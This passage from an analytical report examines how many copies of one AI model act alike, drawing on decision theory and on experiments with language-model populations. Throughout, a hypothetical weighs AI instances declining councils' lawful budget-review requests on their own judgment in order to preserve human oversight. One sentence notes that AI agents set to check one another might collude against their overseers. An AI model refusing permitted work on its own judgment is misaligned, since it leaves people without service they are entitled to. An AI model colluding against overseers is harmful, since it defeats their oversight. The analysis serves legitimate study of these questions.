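Eighty copies of a capable model with the same data are close to the extreme case, because they all start with the same best forecast. Warning them about each other doesn't necessarily help, since they may all react in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led about 96% of the AI agents to choose the same road.

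Even a population as varied as Arthur's wouldn't protect the councils, because attendance that averages 60 is often above 60. Exceeding 60 spoils one evening at El Farol, but in the councils' region it would mean that oversight fails.

### Forecasters that update too fast

The people in Arthur's model switched only among fixed rules, whereas modern forecasting systems are retrained. When several systems influence the same outcome, each one's updates change the data that the others learn from. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied when this process converges.

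In this model, several forecasters predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict a price. Each forecaster weights a few known facts to make its forecast. After every round, it adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced its error, by an amount set by its learning rate. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the forecaster's influence, which for a fund could be its capital.

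Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions on the data, the forecasters converge to a stable point, which in this model is also optimal, if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal. They also proved that the system can become chaotic when the forecasters use two facts and share one learning rate, provided that each fact varies more by itself than the two vary together. For any such learning rate, however small, the system is chaotic once total influence exceeds some level. In the sense of chaos used here, defined by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again, so tiny differences at the start make the long run unpredictable.

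In the simulation, one round of updating near the stable point multiplies the error by about 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate and L is the total influence. If η is 0.05 and each forecaster has an influence of 1, the factor with eight forecasters is −0.89. Each error is then on the opposite side of the stable point from the last but smaller, so the errors die out. With nine forecasters the factor is −1.1 and the errors grow. At a total influence of 14 it is −2.15, and the simulated forecasts move chaotically. At that influence, small errors would die out again if the learning rate were below about 0.032. Each forecaster may be making a sensible correction, but together they overcorrect, as the single analyst did with the steep response function.

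In the proof of chaos, all the forecasters start from the same model, as copies would, and so remain identical. But AI instances with fixed weights don't update between tasks, so the result is more relevant to several developers who retrain on outcomes from the same region, or to instances that revise their forecasts from a shared record. The proof covers only one learning method and a linear response, and Piliouras and Yu leave open whether other methods have a similar limit.

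### Reasoning about one instance or about all the copies

An instance deciding whether to help its council can consider its marginal effect, the difference its choice makes if the other copies' choices stay fixed. Or it can consider the policy that all the copies follow and what would happen if they all reasoned as it does.

Suppose that delegating is worth 1 unit to a council and that a failure of oversight does 130 units of harm to the region. For an instance that reasons marginally, its choice affects oversight only if exactly 60 of the other 79 instances help. It should therefore help if the probability of that is less than 1 in 130. This reasoning is right when the other choices are fixed. If 70 councils have already signed contracts, declining the next request does not protect oversight, and that council goes without the service.

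The argument for policy-level reasoning is that copies don't choose independently. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the example of two people who reason identically and must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if neither does, each gets $1,000. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what an act causes, refuses to cooperate because refusing pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. When both reason this way, each gets $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each should instead decide what their shared reasoning should output, as if choosing the answer for two calculators working on the same sum. Both then cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

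Cooperation can be the better choice even when the instances' choices don't always match. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers twins whose choices are only 80% correlated, so each expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.8. At Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, cooperating then yields $800,000 on average, and refusing to cooperate yields $201,000. Cooperating would still yield more if the probability were 51%. If the gain from cooperation were smaller, the probability would have to be higher. An instance may not know how similar the others are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes that agents learn this by including hypotheses about which others reason as they do.

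Causal decision theorists object that an instance's choice doesn't cause the other copies to do anything. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) answers a similar objection by arguing that any agent, including a causal one, would want others, including its own future copies, to behave this way. The argument is more persuasive when applied to the developer, because training a model does cause what all of its copies do. A developer can therefore choose the best common policy on ordinary causal grounds, without settling what an individual instance should think.

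### Why the two can agree, and why the agreement is fragile

With these harms and benefits, the best common policy is for each of the 80 instances to decline with a probability of about 0.36. If all the others follow it, the chance that exactly 60 of them help is about 0.77%. Multiplying that chance by the harm of 130 units gives an expected harm of 1 unit, which equals the benefit of helping. An instance that considers only the effect of its own choice therefore can't do better by departing from the policy.

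This is an example of a general theorem. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if identical agents have the same goal and all follow the best policy they can share, none of them can improve the result by deviating alone. Roughly, if one agent could improve the result by taking some action more often, they could all improve it by taking that action very slightly more often, since usually at most one of them would actually change what it did. The shared policy would then not have been the best.

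The instance has no reason to keep to the policy, however, because it is exactly indifferent. Suppose all the instances believe that the others decline 40% of the time. The chance of being decisive falls to about 0.12%, the expected harm of helping falls to 0.15 units, and all 80 help if they reason marginally. If they believe that the others decline only 32% of the time, the expected harm rises to about 4 units and all 80 decline. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside some special cases, a best common policy that involves randomising is unstable when several agents deviate together. Copies are especially likely to deviate together because they share their mistaken beliefs.

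Marginal reasoning fails more simply if each instance counts only its own council's interests. If oversight fails, each of the 100 councils loses 1.3 units. That is more than the 1 unit a council gains by delegating, but its own choice has at most about an 11% chance of being decisive when the others randomise. So every instance helps its council delegate, and each of the 80 councils ends up 0.3 units worse off than if none had delegated.

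Policy-level reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it can overlook randomising. If an instance asks "what if every copy did this?" and considers only helping or declining, it compares 80 delegations with none. Helping yields 80 − 130, or −50 units, and declining yields 0, so all the copies decline. Randomising would have yielded about 49.5 units. Anthropic's exercise of imagining a thousand users has the same weakness unless the imagined response can vary between users.

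The variation doesn't have to be random. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that agents who can't communicate can still act differently if they are different enough or can randomise reliably. By default, copies rewarded for giving different answers still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans. But the instances work for different councils, so a shared policy based on local facts can lead them to act differently. For example, an instance could decline if its council is among the 20 of the 80 with the most experienced reviewers. Exactly 20 would then decline, with no randomness and no safety margin. This rule is also easier to explain to a council than a refusal by lottery, but it requires every instance to have the same accurate list, and councils might misreport their staff's experience to get the service.

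Building models that can coordinate with their copies without communicating also carries a risk. Some safety plans use several AI agents to check one another, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) warns that powerful agents in this role might instead collude against their overseers. An instance that can silently agree with its copies to protect budget oversight could use the same ability to overlook their mistakes.

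### When other models and people also act

The 0.36 figure applies only if all 80 instances follow the policy. Suppose 40 of the councils use another company's model that always agrees to help. If the remaining 40 instances still decline 36% of the time, about 66 councils delegate on average and oversight fails about 95% of the time. Those instances would have to decline about 65% of the time to reduce the risk to 2%. If 61 councils used the other model, oversight would fail whatever the remaining 19 instances did, and declining would only deprive their councils of the service.

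Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to several teams of identical agents. If each team's policy is the best response to the others' policies, no single agent can improve its own team's result by deviating. But choosing a best response requires information about what the other teams do, and one company's instances may have little information about how another company trained its model.

How councils respond to a refusal also affects the risk of failure. If a quarter of the councils that are turned away buy the service elsewhere, a 36% refusal rate keeps only 27% of the 80 councils from delegating, and the risk of failure rises from 1.4% to about 30%. An instance can't infer these responses from the number of copies. It has to estimate separately how many other copies share its reasoning, how many other systems don't, and how councils respond to a refusal. It would overestimate its influence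 if it treated everyone as a copy, and underestimate it if it treated everyone as independent.

### Harms that grow with each delegation

Acting alike is this dangerous because oversight fails suddenly at a limit. Many other harms grow steadily. Suppose each delegation does the region 0.6 units of harm, because one more council stops training reviewers, and no number of delegations causes a collapse. An instance can compare this harm with the benefit of 1 unit and decide to help, without forecasting what the others will do. Marginal and policy-level reasoning lead to the same decision, and all 80 copies correctly help. If the harm were 1.6 units, they would all correctly decline.

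When harm is steady, correlation doesn't change the average damage, because that depends only on the average number of delegations. But copies still share their errors. If the model estimates the harm at 0.6 units when it is really 1.6, all 80 instances make the same mistake and the region loses 48 units. If the instances had judged separately and half had been right, the region would have lost 24.

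Some harms fall between the two cases, with each additional delegation adding more damage than the last. If the damage is 0.01 times the square of the number of delegations, the average damage depends on the variance of that number as well as its average. When each instance declines 36% of the time, the average damage is 26 units if the instances choose independently and 41 if they all make the same choice.

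A threshold can also act more like a steady harm if nobody knows exactly where it is. Suppose the delegation that causes failure is equally likely to be any from the 41st to the 80th. Each of these adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of failure, or 3.25 units of expected harm. An instance that expects at least 40 others to help therefore has a clear reason to decline, even though its own delegation is very unlikely to be the one that causes the failure. The copies still have to avoid all declining, which would give up 40 worthwhile delegations. But small errors in guessing how many others will help matter much less. One delegation too many does a net 2.25 units of harm on average, compared with 129 when the limit is known to be 60 and the region has already reached it.

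## Experiments with populations of language models

Researchers can run many copies of a model at once to test how they react to a shared forecast. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari did this with a traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They changed one sentence in the daily traffic report, and the average journey became half an hour longer.

### A warning that kept a road empty

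Two identical roads lead from a suburb to a business district. If n of the N drivers choose a road, each of them takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of the drivers choose the first road, the average over everyone is

average time = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)².

An even split is best, with an average of 60 minutes. If 50 drivers each toss a coin, the average is 60.8 minutes, because chance makes the split slightly uneven.

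Each of the 50 drivers was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. Each driver received the rules, its own road and travel time for each of the past five days, and an instruction to consider how others might react. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari compared four daily broadcasts, each in ten runs of 60 days. The first contained no traffic information. The second gave both roads' travel times from the day before, and the third was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth gave the same tip with a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

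| Broadcast | Share choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Both travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| Tip | 54% | 64 minutes |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the drivers switched roads every morning, and the traffic jam moved with them. With the tip, they split almost evenly between the roads. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road every day, leaving the other almost empty. The warning lengthened the average journey by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten pairs of runs.

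The forecast was self-defeating, because about half the drivers took the recommended road when they saw only the tip, but almost none did once the broadcast predicted that others would take it. When 47 drivers were on one road and 3 on the other, each of the 47 took 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could have switched alone and taken 26.4 minutes.

### Why experience did not correct it

The warning was wrong every day, but drivers still heeded it when the researchers extended the runs to day 100. This was partly because the broadcast didn't depend on whether earlier warnings had been right. The road drivers avoided was still less crowded the next day, so the broadcast recommended it again with the same warning.

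The drivers could have learned from the results but didn't. In groups of 20, drivers who had a slow journey on the crowded road switched only 3% of the time. The few who tried the empty road and had a fast journey always went back to the crowded road the next day. In one run, 89% of the reasons drivers gave for their choices mentioned crowding or other drivers switching. They may have treated each warning as news about that morning only, so results from earlier mornings could not disprove it. However, a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a choice.

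Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average only from 95 to 86 minutes, and two of five runs still got stuck on one road. Adding the same times to the tip alone raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many drivers then followed the tip.

The pattern ended when the message changed. On day 31 of some runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times. Between 86% and 98% of the drivers changed roads that morning, which moved the jam to the other road. Over the following days, the average travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

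Warning five drivers in a group of 20 worked better than warning all or none. When the other drivers received travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. About 70% of the drivers who read travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4% of those who read the warning. Warning about 30% of the group therefore brings the share of all drivers choosing that road close to half.

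### Other models and more reasoning

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted in the same direction but more weakly. The warning cut the share of drivers following the tip from about 25% to 13% in both models, yet lengthened the average journey by only 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Uneven splits and day-to-day swings both lengthen journeys in this game. The warning made the splits more uneven but the swings smaller, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

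The effect of reasoning differed between the two models. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with 92 without reasoning. With reasoning, the warning still made journeys longer in every pair of runs, but no run got stuck on one road. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, avoided getting stuck without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it got stuck in all ten runs, including the five in which drivers saw only the tip. In one of those five, 88% of the stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Luna seems to have produced the same forecast without being given the warning, so leaving a forecast out of the message doesn't guarantee that agents won't act on it.

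### People on the same roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with higher pay for shorter journeys. The groups averaged 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning. Most people said the broadcast had influenced them. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and they kept these habits throughout the game. Only 11 of the 120 people who saw the warning followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

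Another 240 people played in groups that included GPT-5.4 mini agents, all with the tip and warning. With 5 agents among 20 drivers, people and agents both averaged 61 minutes. With 15 agents, the 5 people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people learned to take it, with the share who did rising from 62% in the first few days to 95% in the last ten. Five people were too few to balance the roads, because even if they all took the recommended one, the 15 agents would still need 80 minutes on the other.

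The people didn't need to know what they were exploiting. When agents made up a quarter of the drivers in their group, people guessed 63% on average. If clients bear the consequences of what their agents do, the people who drove themselves would have done much better than those who delegated, a difference that the whole-group average of 71 minutes doesn't show.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari list several limitations. The game has two identical roads and immediate feedback, and the instructions to think about other drivers may have encouraged the avoidance. The people and the all-agent groups played at different times and with different incentives. Groups with more people filled up first, so the order of recruitment might explain some of the differences between the mixed groups. Nobody has yet tried the game with different models reading the same warning, which would show whether mixing models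 prevents the problem.

### A resource with room for two

Mori and Johnson tested language models in a small version of the El Farol problem. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided each round whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent earned a point if it requested the resource and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed out and there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

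When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that chose by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute the difference to agents reasoning alike and so acting together.

The scoring may explain much of it, though. If four players each request with the same probability, and none can gain by changing it alone, that probability is about 65% under these rules. Independent choices at that rate overload the resource 57% of the time, and the smaller models did about as well. The agents' assigned personalities also mattered a great deal. In runs with three agents and room for one, three "optimists" overloaded the resource 89% of the time and three "risk-averse" agents 25%. Their choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated in both cases. Three agents who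 each independently request 80% of the time would overload the resource in 90% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between large and small models is also uncertain, because personalities and other settings varied between runs. Most of the models are now old. The study shows that groups of language models can manage a shared limit badly, but it provides weaker evidence than the road experiment that this happens because their reasoning is similar.

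### Herds that do not turn back

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which agents could simply follow the crowd, unlike the road game, where drivers did better by avoiding it. The paper adapted the Music Lab experiment of Salganik, Watts and Peter Dodds, in which people saw the true download counts of unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Later agents saw counts that included these recommendations.

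Hashemi and colleagues ran this experiment on 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw no counts, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. Eight separate populations of 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order, and another eight of the same size saw the titles ranked by count.

The counts shifted every model's recommendations away from what its agents chose independently. When titles were unranked, the difference between the two distributions of recommendations was on average about nine times as large as in the original human experiment. When titles were ranked, it was about four times as large. With ranked titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did in all 13 models, so an early lead worked like a self-fulfilling forecast.

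Human listeners had partly corrected such mistakes. In 15 of 16 human populations, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the language models, the match improved in some populations and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when titles were ranked. Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level with ranked titles. But populations that herded less did not reliably correct their mistakes.

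The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to songs and chose how many to sample, whereas the agents read lyrics and always chose four. The agents also had no incentive to be right. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed before anyone can attribute the difference to the models.

Language models also join bank runs in simulations. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), models played depositors, and 81% of those with uninsured deposits withdrew their money. So did 35% of those with insured deposits, who had much less to lose if a bank failed.

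### Forecasting how many others will join

An instance that reasons about its copies has to forecast what they will do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 GPT-5 agents to make such forecasts in a game where each participant makes joining more attractive to the rest. An agent that joins receives

its own value + β × (number of others who join) − price.

The agents' own values run from 0 to 49, and β is the strength of the network effect. If everyone expects N participants, about 50 − price + βN will join. The slope of this response function is β, which was 0.25 or 0.75, so it has a single fixed point. For example, at a price of 27.49 with β = 0.25, a forecast of 30 participants comes true.

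With no history of earlier rounds, the agents' forecasts typically missed the fixed point by 6.7 participants with the weak effect and 14.0 with the strong one. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. A history helped when prices had moved steadily. With falling prices and the strong effect, the error fell from 17.2 with the shortest history to 5.0 with the longest. When prices had swung up and down towards a middle value, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9.

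Liu and colleagues measured how far forecasts were from the theoretical fixed point, not from the actual outcome. If all 50 agents overestimated the fixed point by 14 with the strong effect, their forecasts would draw in about 10.5 extra participants, and each forecast would be wrong by only 3.5. With the weak effect, if they all overestimated it by 6.7, each forecast would be wrong by 5.0. So the agents that were further from the fixed point may have had less reason to notice their error. The laboratory markets that Hommes describes have the same property. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) repeated that kind of market with language models and found that the models followed trends under positive feedback, much as people do.

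### Different models, similar mistakes

The hundred councils could buy their AI from several companies, which would help if the companies' models made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

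If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent forecasts would. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this equals about 1.2 independent forecasts, while Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.

Some of this correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. If two good forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, they will both be wrong by 0.5 in the same direction whatever happens. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models. If the models had known as much as the crowd, unavoidable surprises could have produced a correlation of up to about 0.5. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

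Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the truth but not detectably towards the models' forecasts. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

Newer models have similar problems. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) report that the best AI forecasting systems approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But many leading models make highly correlated predictions, and the best combinations used accurate models that differed from one another. Combining copies of a single model helps even less than combining different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture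 in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent.

Better models may not solve this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites measurements on more than three hundred models in which the larger and more accurate models had the most correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If two companies' models both misjudged the danger to budget oversight, using both would give the region little protection.

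Models with similar forecasts can still act differently. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and Gemini all became more reluctant to take the recommended road after the warning, but only GPT-5.4 mini's drivers got stuck. To know how a mixed group will behave, developers need to measure both what each model predicts and how it acts on a forecast.

### Predicting a crowd from one agent

Such measurements are much easier with language models than with people, because researchers can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used repeated trials of this kind to predict how a political post would spread through simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and decided whether to share it too.

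The researchers first measured how a single agent responds when accounts it follows share a post. For each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post too, and recorded how often it answered yes. In the simulation, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. If its probability of answering yes is 0.1 after one contact shares, 0.3 after two and 0.6 after three, the chance that it has shared the post after all three decisions is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%. A standard theory of cascades then gives the level of sharing that reproduces itself, which is again a fixed point.

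The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed before it spread to most of the network. But they were accurate only when the measurement included how many accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Averaging over such differences led to large errors. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged response predicted that a post would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, when it actually needed between 4% and 13% of the network.

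Baumann and Starnini call the agreement "expected" because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. They used one small model, one set of instructions and four posts. Testing agents with memories and different instructions would take many more measurements, and even this simple case took about two million queries per post.

The road results fit this finding. Testing the warning on a few hundred separate GPT-5.4 mini agents would have shown that about 4% took the recommended road, making the jam predictable. Predictions were less accurate for mixed groups. When 5 of 20 agents received the warning, adding up the separate responses of agents with and without it predicted that 53% of drivers would be on the busier road, but the average was 64%. For groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the same method predicted 85%, but the actual figure was 76% because the people had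 changed their behaviour in response to the agents.

A developer could therefore estimate how many of the 80 instances would decline by giving the forecast to many test copies, each with a different council's circumstances. Asking an instance what its copies will do is much less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour in nine kinds of test and found a correlation of only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well. An instance that tries to forecast its copies by introspection may therefore be describing AI systems in general.

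### When feedback takes years

The tendency to react alike should carry over to slow harms, because it doesn't depend on repeated play. In some runs of the road game, drivers saw only travel times for 30 days, and the tip and warning first appeared on day 31. That day, none of them chose the less crowded road. The 80 instances could respond just as uniformly to the first forecast they read.

Correction is much less likely to carry over to council budgeting. In these experiments, it happened only after many rounds of quick feedback. People in the mixed groups needed most of 40 days to settle on the emptier road, and GPT-5 agents forecast participation better only after a steady run of past results. Councils set their budgets once a year, so 40 rounds would take 40 years, and a region that lost its experienced reviewers in the third year couldn't go back and try again. The road experiment may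 even overstate how readily people would correct slow harms, since its drivers kept making a serious mistake that they could have discovered any morning.

Researchers could simulate years of decisions quickly by having language models play the councils and their staff. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) suggests that the models would not reproduce how people's behaviour changes over time, which such a simulation most needs to capture. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, eight of eleven models started with contributions similar to people's. Human contributions usually decline over time, but the models' contributions did not. Allowing players to punish those who gave too little raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. Simulated councils might therefore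 be a misleading guide to decisions in the tenth year, even if they gave a fair idea of those in the first.

The closest laboratory equivalent to the councils' region is the collective-risk dilemma, the kind of disaster-prevention game that Góis and colleagues modelled. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a version for large populations. As in the councils' case, the group does best when exactly the required number contribute. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which also studies the dilemma with language models, notes that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high. But the designers of these games fix the threshold in advance, and players who suffer the disaster lose their winnings soon after they choose. The games don't include the slow loss of skill that would bring a real region to its limit.

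Other researchers have started to measure that loss directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects early evidence that people become worse at overseeing AI. Experienced developers, for example, treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. These studies examine the harm but do not test whether anyone can forecast how far it will go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating AI's effects on society as "emerging", and the effects as too diffuse to characterise with high confidence.

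Nobody seems to have compared an AI's forecasts of a slow structural harm with what later happened, or tested whether such forecasts stay accurate once many instances act on them. Researchers could start by asking several models how many councils in each region will, in five years, still employ someone who can check a budget unaided. They could then let AI instances act on the forecasts in some regions, keep the forecasts sealed in others, and count the councils that still employ such a person five years later.

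## How users and institutions respond to an AI's refusals

A council whose AI instance declines to review its budget still needs the review done. It can accept the refusal and have its staff do the work by hand, but if nobody on the staff can still do a task, accepting the refusal means the task doesn't get done. The council can also change the request, perhaps asking the AI to check only the arithmetic while staff judge the spending. It can switch providers, or try to change the rules, for example by pressing the national government to require providers to accept all lawful work.

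Human review continues if the council's staff do the work after the AI refuses, and most of it continues if the AI checks only the arithmetic. If the council switches to another provider, the region is no better off than if the AI had helped. A change in the rules could end the refusals for every council at once.

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, a much larger customer than the councils, both changed providers and used the law. Anthropic would not let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". In this case a company refused contract terms, whereas the councils' AI declines a task, but the customer had similar options. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other companies'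 models by September. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's research, said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The department now uses several, so a later refusal by any one company would matter less.

The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August, a federal judge struck down one designation and a government-wide ban on the company's products. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets that ruling as letting the department choose another provider but not punish Anthropic for refusing. In September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense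 News, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Adapting to a known rule

People who know when an AI will refuse can adapt in advance. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which people change their own data to get a better decision from a known rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students whose parents own more books do better at school. If schools used book ownership to choose students, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

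The paper models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant can then change their data, and does so if being accepted is worth more than the effort or money it takes. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant's original data correctly, so it needs a rule that still works after the changes.

Suppose a school wants children from families with more than 100 books, and every family would pay for up to 60 more books to get a place. If the school requires just over 100 books, families with as few as about 41 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 160, only families that started with more than 100 will qualify. The school then gets the students it wanted, but many of their parents have bought books they had no use for.

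Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for learning nearly optimal rules when the costs have a simple form, as in the example of books. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little.

Suppose the AI reviews budgets only for councils that keep at least two trained reviewers. A council with one could train a second or give a clerk the title of reviewer. Either would satisfy the rule, but only training would help the region. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the same model can describe both gaming and genuine self-improvement, so counting the councils that meet the rule would not show how they had met it.

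Keeping the rule secret is a poor defence. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also makes people's responses harder to predict, because people respond to what they believe the rule is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that a decision-maker who hides the rule may not know what those beliefs are. Lucas wanted governments to announce their policies for a similar reason.

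### Which side adapts faster

The Jury moves first in this game, and the Contestant responds immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on which side adapts faster, with the slower side in effect moving first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can write emails to suit it. If the filter retrains every few hours, spammers who change their emails once a week have to anticipate how it will react. Ride-hailing drivers have deliberately moved first by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then coming back.

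A firm and the people it judges can both do better when the people move first. In one of the paper's models, a firm predicts an outcome from a feature that people can inflate. Suppose they can inflate it by up to 2 units, the feature has a variance of 1, and each honest unit adds 1 to the outcome. If the firm commits to a rule first, people inflate by the full 2 units. The firm expects this and gives each unit a weight of only 0.2, so people raise their predicted outcome by 0.4. If the firm retrains faster than people adapt, people effectively move first. They know that heavy inflation will make the firm discount the feature, so they do best by inflating by 1 unit. The firm then gives each unit a weight of 0.5, and people raise their predicted outcome by 0.5. The firm's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

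The region could do worse if its councils move before the AI. Suppose the AI declines only while declining could still save regional oversight, and the developer updates this judgement every month. Councils set their budgets once a year, so they move first. If more than 60 dismiss their reviewers before asking the AI for help, refusing will no longer protect oversight, and the AI will help them all. Councils that understand this rule therefore have a reason to dismiss their reviewers early. An AI that declined even when it was too late to save oversight would remove this incentive, but some councils would then go without a service for no benefit to the region.

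### Measuring the power to change behaviour

How much a refusal achieves depends on how far the provider can change what councils do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of people the firm deals with, and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as changes to its algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause.

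Let the distance be 1 if a council changes its decision to delegate and 0 if it doesn't. If the provider's only option is to decline all its councils' requests, P is the share of the 100 councils that it can keep from delegating. To save oversight, the provider must keep at least 20 councils from delegating, so P must be at least 0.20.

Nobody seems to have measured P for an AI's refusals, but *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured it for online search. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them. For each search, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making a small change, such as swapping the top two results. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

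Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with ads and boxes reduced the result's clicks by 66%. In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, so the ranking was partly self-fulfilling. The ranking also contained real information, because Google's first choice did better in first place than other results did when they were placed there.

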